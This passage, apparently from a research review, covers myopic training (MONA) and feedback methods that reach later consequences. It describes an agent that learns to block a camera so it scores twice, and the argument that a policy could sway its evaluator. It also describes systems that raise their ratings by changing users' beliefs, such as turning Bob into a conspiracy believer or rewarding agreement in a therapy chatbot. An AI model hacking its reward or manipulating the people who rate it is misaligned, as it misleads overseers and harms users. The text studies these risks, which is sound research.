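*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tested several kinds of approval in the camera task, including exact forecasts, noisy ones, deliberately wrong ones and forecasts by a trained model. For the last kind, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval.

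| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the full training runs. The last column is Heath's own result, mostly from single runs. Training lasted the equivalent of about 30 full-length episodes, and the policy usually failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

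The learned approval also departs from MONA's purpose, because a classifier that predicts the hack needs examples already identified as hacks, and MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can identify them. Heath leaves approval based on simulated results to future work, so the evidence that such approval brings hacking back still comes from the original loan experiment.

### What does the short horizon cost?

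Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because only ordinary training maximises total reward. The loss is harmless when the extra reward comes from hacking, but it matters when the reward is reliable and people don't understand the best strategy.

The MONA paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An evaluator who agreed with them would have given it low approval, and MONA would have trained the policy not to play it. Ordinary training could discover the move because winning at Go is a perfectly specified reward.

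A policy trained with MONA can still choose actions that the evaluator wouldn't. Suppose the approval for an action is the return an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best policy under MONA then does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can choose the action after which the expert would earn the most, even if the expert would have chosen a worse one. Evaluators can also approve of plans they couldn't have invented, as long as they understand the plans.

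The developer also has to choose how large each step is. MONA treats everything within a step as one action, so the learner could complete a hack within a step that covers a week's work. But if each step is a single keystroke, the evaluator has little to judge. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the evaluator can assess accurately, and admit that this limit may be severe for a highly capable system. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the models of the day, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

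Ordinary RLHF for chatbots already resembles MONA, since it gives a reply no credit for ratings in later turns. A chatbot trained this way has no incentive to give a poor answer now in order to earn better ratings later in the conversation. Training it to maximize ratings across the whole conversation would remove that protection. But only the learner's short-sightedness is built into RLHF. The evaluator is far-sighted only if raters consider what happens after the reply.

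### Does good approval bring the danger back?

In 2020 Ngo questioned whether myopic training made AI systems safer at all, a challenge that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. One argument against it is that accurate approval already contains the long-term reasoning that the short horizon was supposed to remove. Let the score be the immediate reward plus approval. For any such scores, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same policy optimal:

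ordinary reward = score of this action − γ × best score available at the next step

In the debt example with γ = 0.9, spending has a total value of 17.2, repaying 18, and being solvent 20. If the evaluator gives exactly these scores, the formula turns them into rewards of 17.2 − 0.9 × 18 = 1 for spending and 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 for repaying, which are the example's original rewards. A policy that predicts the evaluator's scores well may have to account for the same distant consequences as a policy that maximises those rewards, so myopic training needn't produce a policy that accounts only for the present.

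Defenders of myopic training generally accept this. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave. A policy might still acquire long-term goals in some other way and pursue them.

But the formula doesn't make the two kinds of training interchangeable in practice. In the programming example at γ = 1, if the program scores in the table are the best available, the equivalent reward for writing tests would subtract 0.92 points from the repeated test and 0.20 from the varied ones. This exactly cancels the advantage of easy tests. Developers who use ordinary training don't make this correction, and without it the policy learned to hack from the same scores.

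Another defence is that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in rewards. Suppose an evaluator wrongly awards 10 points in one unusual situation. At γ = 0.9, an ordinary learner four steps away credits its first step towards that situation with 6.6 points, so it learns to seek it out. A MONA learner has no such reason to go there. It would exploit the mistake only if it got there for some other reason, or if the evaluator also approved of the steps that led there.

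That last possibility is the critics' main concern. Suppose a policy writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an evaluator judges whether each paragraph will help make the book a bestseller. To judge the opening, the evaluator has to predict what follows. If the policy is going to include propaganda in later chapters, and the evaluator predicts those chapters in enough detail, the propaganda may sway the evaluator before it has been written. The opening then earns more approval, so the evaluator's forecast carries the mistake back to earlier paragraphs, much as the learner's forecast would.

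A rougher forecast might avoid this, since someone can judge where a plot is going without imagining every persuasive sentence. The critics reply that many useful tasks need precise forecasts. To approve a particular bolt for a rocket, an evaluator may have to know how the policy will use it months later. Forecasts too vague to manipulate the evaluator may therefore be too vague to train a competent engineer.

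Predicting whether an action will work is also harder than seeing whether it did. In ordinary training, the evaluator can wait for the reply to an email and reward the agent then if the email worked. Under MONA, the evaluator has to rate the email before the reply arrives. If it were allowed to wait and then rate the email itself, it would have the missing information, and the learner still wouldn't have to trace a later reward back to the email. But the approval would then depend on a real result, so a policy that could manipulate the reply could earn approval for doing so.

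The experiments don't settle this disagreement. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the grid the researchers computed the approval from a policy they already knew was good. Neither setup tested whether an evaluator could guide a long task without being open to manipulation.

Much depends on whether the evaluator can stay more capable than the policy it trains. Leike and colleagues propose using AI assistants to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by summarising it or checking parts of it. They meant this help for judging results, but an evaluator could also use it to make forecasts. The evaluator would then approve a move like AlphaGo's if the assistants could explain why it was good, but it would have to distinguish a true explanation from a merely convincing one.

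## Can feedback be made to cover later consequences, and at what risk?

Developers can help an evaluator judge later consequences by simulating the next few turns of a conversation, waiting until the conversation ends, or asking the user again days or weeks later. MONA keeps real outcomes out of training because a policy can learn to manipulate them. The methods below carry some of that risk, but they provide information that the evaluator couldn't have predicted.

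| Method | What the score measures | Added delay | Main source of noise | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating later turns | How the conversation would probably go | Computing time | An unrealistic simulated user | The developer, who pays for the extra text |
| Judging whole conversations | How the conversation went | The rest of the conversation | One judgment shared among many replies | Raters, who have to read everything |
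| Asking users again | What users think after acting on the advice | Days or weeks | Missing answers and unrelated events | Users, who give up time and privacy |

### Simulating the next few turns

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but guesses at several details, such as whether to drop common words. Another asks about the details first. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored two such replies. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness rated the guess higher. Both replies scored zero for correct code, since the first had the wrong code and the second had none. The question scored much higher than the guess only when the score included the next few turns, in which the chatbot used the simulated user's answers to write correct code.

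CollabLLM gives each reply the average, over several simulated continuations, of

task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success is scored by comparing the final product with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given the goal but instructed to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.

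In training, Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of up to two turns for each reply, so scoring one reply could take six more user messages and six more replies. The average of three continuations is noisy. If the better of two replies leads to conversations that score 0.1 higher on average, and the scores for each reply have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging three continuations of each would rank the replies correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for thirty.

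They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the untrained model, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions:

| Simulated test | Untrained | Untrained, with prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target | 32.2% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Code tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents | 46% | 62% | 92% |

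The paper's headline 18.5 per cent gain in task performance is a relative improvement over the prompted model, equal to 2 to 4 percentage points. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included it.

On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained a version on the same reward with no simulated turns, so the versions differed only in how far ahead the evaluator looked. Those trained with one to three simulated later turns produced better documents, with less text and more interaction, than the version trained with none. The studies of process and outcome rewards lacked this kind of controlled comparison, although this one used the same simulated user in training and testing.

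The researchers then asked 201 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three chatbots, over at least eight turns. Average satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished in 10.4 per cent less time. Of those using CollabLLM, 56.9 per cent rated their document very good, compared with 39.3 per cent for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose.

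People in the study liked the trained chatbot, but the results don't show that the longer horizon was the reason, because nobody used a version trained on immediate rewards. The last ratings also came at the end of sessions that averaged 28 minutes, and nobody checked whether a personal statement helped its writer get a job.

Training also made CollabLLM less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the share of clear questions it did not answer directly rose from 10 per cent before training to 28 per cent after. The share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification rose from 16 to 53 per cent. One person in the user study complained of having to repeat information.

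### Does the simulated user behave like a real one?

A policy trained on simulated turns can learn to suit the simulator instead of people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a small chatbot with the same judges and scoring rules but different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model after further training on messages real users had sent to chatbots.

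| | Untrained | Trained with role-player | Trained with realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the realistic simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Share of comparisons won against the untrained chatbot, judged by people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-player would have seen a gain of 20 points and no real difference between the two trained chatbots. But in the user study, where 283 people did the same kinds of writing task as in CollabLLM, participants didn't prefer the chatbot trained with the role-player to the untrained one. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help significantly either, whereas using a larger realistic simulator did.

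Real users' messages are harder to handle because people leave things out, change direction and get frustrated. The researchers also trained a chatbot with a role-player that was given real users' opening messages. When tested with the realistic simulator, this chatbot fell further behind the one trained with that simulator as conversations got longer, so simulation errors may matter more over longer horizons. The researchers point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the chatbot it talks to.

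Other successors to CollabLLM also focus on the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) trains the policy through live exchanges with a simulator already fitted to user behaviour, instead of on fixed conversation logs. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on whole conversations with a learned simulator and turns the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes on individual replies.

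### Judging whole conversations

A rater can't tell whether a clarifying question was worth asking until the user has answered. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore have the evaluator compare two complete conversations that start the same way. A seller's high opening price, for example, may look like a mistake on its own but turn out to be part of a successful negotiation.

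Their algorithm values a reply by the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one produced by a rival policy. It seeks a policy that no other policy beats on average, so the evaluator's preferences needn't fit a single scale of scores. In the main test, a language model taught a simulated student about a topic, and an AI judge compared the lessons using written principles of good teaching. Training on whole lessons gave better results than training on single turns. But the judge assessed only the conversation, and no real student took a test afterwards.

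Like other outcome rewards, a comparison of whole conversations can penalise a good reply in a bad conversation. But scoring each turn separately doesn't necessarily help. *UserRL* (2025) tested several scoring schemes with simulated users and reported better results from scores for whole conversations than from finer distinctions between turns.

Wu and colleagues object that methods of this kind learn only which replies tend to occur in successful conversations, not which replies cause the success. A polite reply may earn credit because easy-going users, whose conversations tend to succeed anyway, receive more polite replies. This objection is strongest when the method learns from a fixed log of past conversations. When the policy tries different replies at random from the same starting point, the variation works like an experiment, and the method will learn which replies help, given enough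 conversations.

### Measuring what happens days later

Companies can already record whether users come back, but they can't learn much from this about which reply was better. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour after each reply, including agreement, new insights, complaints and returning within several days.

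When researchers scored candidate replies only by the predicted chance that the user would return, the best candidate typically led by 0.010. Scoring them by a weighted mix of 26 behaviours gave a lead of 0.140. In simulated conversations, choosing replies for user agreement alone achieved 95 per cent of the mix's gain in predicted returns. But rewarding signs of a good relationship, such as agreement, also led users to write less and show less distress. The researchers attribute the drop in distress to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

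Delayed signals can be useful in training when combined with immediate ones. A chatbot trained on both brought more users back in a live test. The company didn't measure changes in users' symptoms at this scale, because questionnaires are a burden and many people stop answering them. It cites evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more, but people who recover may just as well have no reason to return. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly combines several measures because no single signal fully captures long-term value to users.

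A more direct approach is to ask people what they think after they have acted. Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating after a conversation about travel, shopping, homework or one of six other topics. If the user later opens an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for a second rating. It then asks permission to share the user's browsing history from the time in between.

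Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight, with an average change of −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy described by ChatGPT, then learned it had been repealed.

This is very limited evidence of a general decline in trust. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, and only the result for trust was statistically significant. It would not have been significant after a standard correction for five tests. About 69 per cent of the recorded conversations were about homework. BITE doesn't train a model or measure outcomes objectively, so Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias.

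Collecting enough of these ratings to train a model would also be expensive. At the same rate, matching the roughly 33,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model would take about 3,700 people two weeks. Each rating would cover only one answer, whereas an ordinary reward model needs comparisons between answers. A user can't follow two conflicting plans for the same debt and report which worked better, so to get comparisons, developers would have to randomly give different answers to similar users.

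### Changing what the person wants

A debt chatbot rewarded for users' satisfaction a year later could earn that reward by helping them clear their debts, or by persuading them that debt is nothing to worry about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system rewarded for later satisfaction can increase its reward by changing the person who gives the rating.

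In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one +100. Suppose that showing him nothing scores 0. The total for showing him conspiracy theories at every step then depends on which Bob does the rating:

| Steps | Bob at each moment | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
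|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, changing him produces a higher total from the third step on. If the steps never end and the learner discounts later ratings, it does so whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A follow-up survey would collect its rating from the Bob of the last column, so it would reward changing him even after a single step. The simulated shop avoided this problem because the customer needed 8K resolution and no conversation could change that.

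Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks where a person can be changed from one set of preferences to a second, the change can't be undone, and chance plays no part. If the person's average rating per step can be higher after the change than without it, a learner with a long enough horizon will always make the change. For example, if changing someone lowers the total rating by 100 points once and then raises it by 1 point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 100 steps.

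A short horizon isn't always safer. A misleading headline may get a click immediately but later reduce the reader's trust in the website. A system that counts only the click will choose that headline, while one that also counts later effects may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait but create an incentive to encourage addiction.

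These proofs and constructed examples don't show how often real systems change people's preferences. The longer-horizon experiments by Williams and colleagues were too unstable to settle the question. The results from Ash are a more direct warning, because rewarding agreement alone produced predicted returns nearly as high as the full mix did.

### How repeated retraining produces foresight

Keeping the learner short-sighted may not prevent these incentives if developers repeatedly retrain it on long-term results. Many recommender systems, for example, choose each item without planning a sequence. They predict a long-term measure, such as total viewing time in a session, for each item they could show and pick the one with the highest prediction.

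Suppose a video site has to choose the first and second video of each session. Starting with news leads to 20 minutes of viewing. Starting with a conspiracy video leads to 5 minutes if news follows and 60 if another conspiracy video follows. The original system follows a conspiracy video with news nine times out of ten, and every version makes a few choices at random:

| Choice | Average viewing time under the original system | After one retraining |
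|---|---|---|
| First video: news | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| First video: conspiracy | 10.5 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Second video, after conspiracy: news | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Second video, after conspiracy: conspiracy | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The retrained system uses the first column of results and starts with news, so it looks harmless. But it also learns to follow any conspiracy video with another. That raises the average for sessions that start with a conspiracy video, so after a second retraining the system starts with one. It has learned a two-step strategy, even though each version only picked the item with the best prediction.

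Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle is policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. A predictor trained on the latest system's results estimates how valuable each choice would be if that system made all the later choices. Picking the choice with the highest estimate then gives a system at least as good, and the next round starts from that new system. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle converges on the policy that far-sighted reinforcement learning would find. A developer who examined only one round would therefore underestimate the system's effective horizon, which is as long as the period covered by the longest-term measure it is trained on.

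The effect is weaker in practice because accurate predictions are hard to get, users change between rounds, and websites filter and reorder recommendations for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much weaker. The argument also applies to chatbots. Zhu and colleagues describe choosing the reply with the best predicted behaviour as one step of policy improvement. Retraining the predictor on conversations with the improved chatbot would allow another step.

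### Limits, earlier selves and independent outcomes

Using the ratings of Bob's earlier self, which are negative at every step, would remove the incentive to change him. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought. People can also be wrong about what will suit them later. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, and pushes him into a life he then hates.

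Developers could instead limit the system's influence by allowing only policies under which people's preferences develop as they would have without the system. This would rule out turning Bob into a believer, but it would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or therapist. Developers would also have to estimate how each person would have changed anyway, and for that they would need at least a comparison group that doesn't use the system.

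Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence. The system may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would prefer the result to having no system. It could help someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because the present self, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. In Bob's case, the rule requires the system to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives they compare, including this one, either permits some harmful influence or is sometimes too cautious to be useful.

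Measuring outcomes independently of the user's opinion avoids part of the problem. A chatbot can't lower a debt by persuading someone to stop worrying about it, or raise a pupil's test result by making the lesson feel successful. But someone still has to choose which outcome to measure, and a policy can exploit a narrow choice. For example, a chatbot rewarded for quick loan repayment might encourage a user to give up medical treatment to pay off the loan sooner.

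Independent outcomes are also very noisy. Suppose better advice reduces users' debts by an average of $100 after a year, and the standard deviation of debt between users is $5,000. A trial would need about 39,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size might be practical for comparing two versions of a popular chatbot, but not for scoring individual replies. Developers could train on faster signals and use such trials to check whether those signals still predict the outcome, although each check would take a year.
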